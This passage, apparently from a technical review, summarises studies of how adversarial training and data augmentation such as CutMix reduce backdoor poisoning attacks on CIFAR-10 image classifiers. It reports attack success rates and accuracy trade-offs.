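Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the effect depends on the size and kind of change. They put a small patch on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the attacker's class. As the allowed change in brightness grew to 12 levels, the attack's success rate rose to 100%. At 16 levels the attack almost never worked, but accuracy had dropped to about 70%.

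Training against changes that shift pixels to new positions worked much better, probably because the shifts distort the patch.

| Trigger | Training | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Standard | 100% | 94.8% |
| Small patch | Adversarial shifts in position | 3% | 84.2% |
| Small patch | Random shifts in position | 45% | 83.7% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Standard | 98% | 94.5% |
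| Faint picture over the whole image | Adversarial changes in brightness | 5% | 87.2% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Random noise | 57% | 86.9% |

Adversarial training with shifts worked poorly against the faint-picture trigger. A network can therefore have a wide margin against one kind of change and still be easy to poison with a trigger of another kind. Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of adversarial training and lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 97% to 2%, but accuracy fell from 94% to 82%.

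### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its training images, usually with little extra time or loss of accuracy. Geiping and colleagues tested CutMix, which pastes a patch from one training image onto another, against an attack that put a trigger on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. CutMix reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 26% when the trigger was a noisy checkerboard, and from 80% to 26% when it was a logo. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

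Pasting patches of random noise onto the training images worked almost as well against the checkerboard trigger, which then succeeded 30% of the time, but the logo trigger still succeeded 66% of the time. As with adversarial training, the protection depended on how closely the changes to the training images resembled the trigger. Geiping and colleagues did not measure margins here, and a simpler explanation than a wider margin is that a network trained on unrelated patches in every class learns not to use a patch to predict the class.

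Augmentation also strengthened the certificates of Wang and colleagues' voting ensembles, but it did so by letting the same data support more votes, which doesn't require any network's boundary to change.
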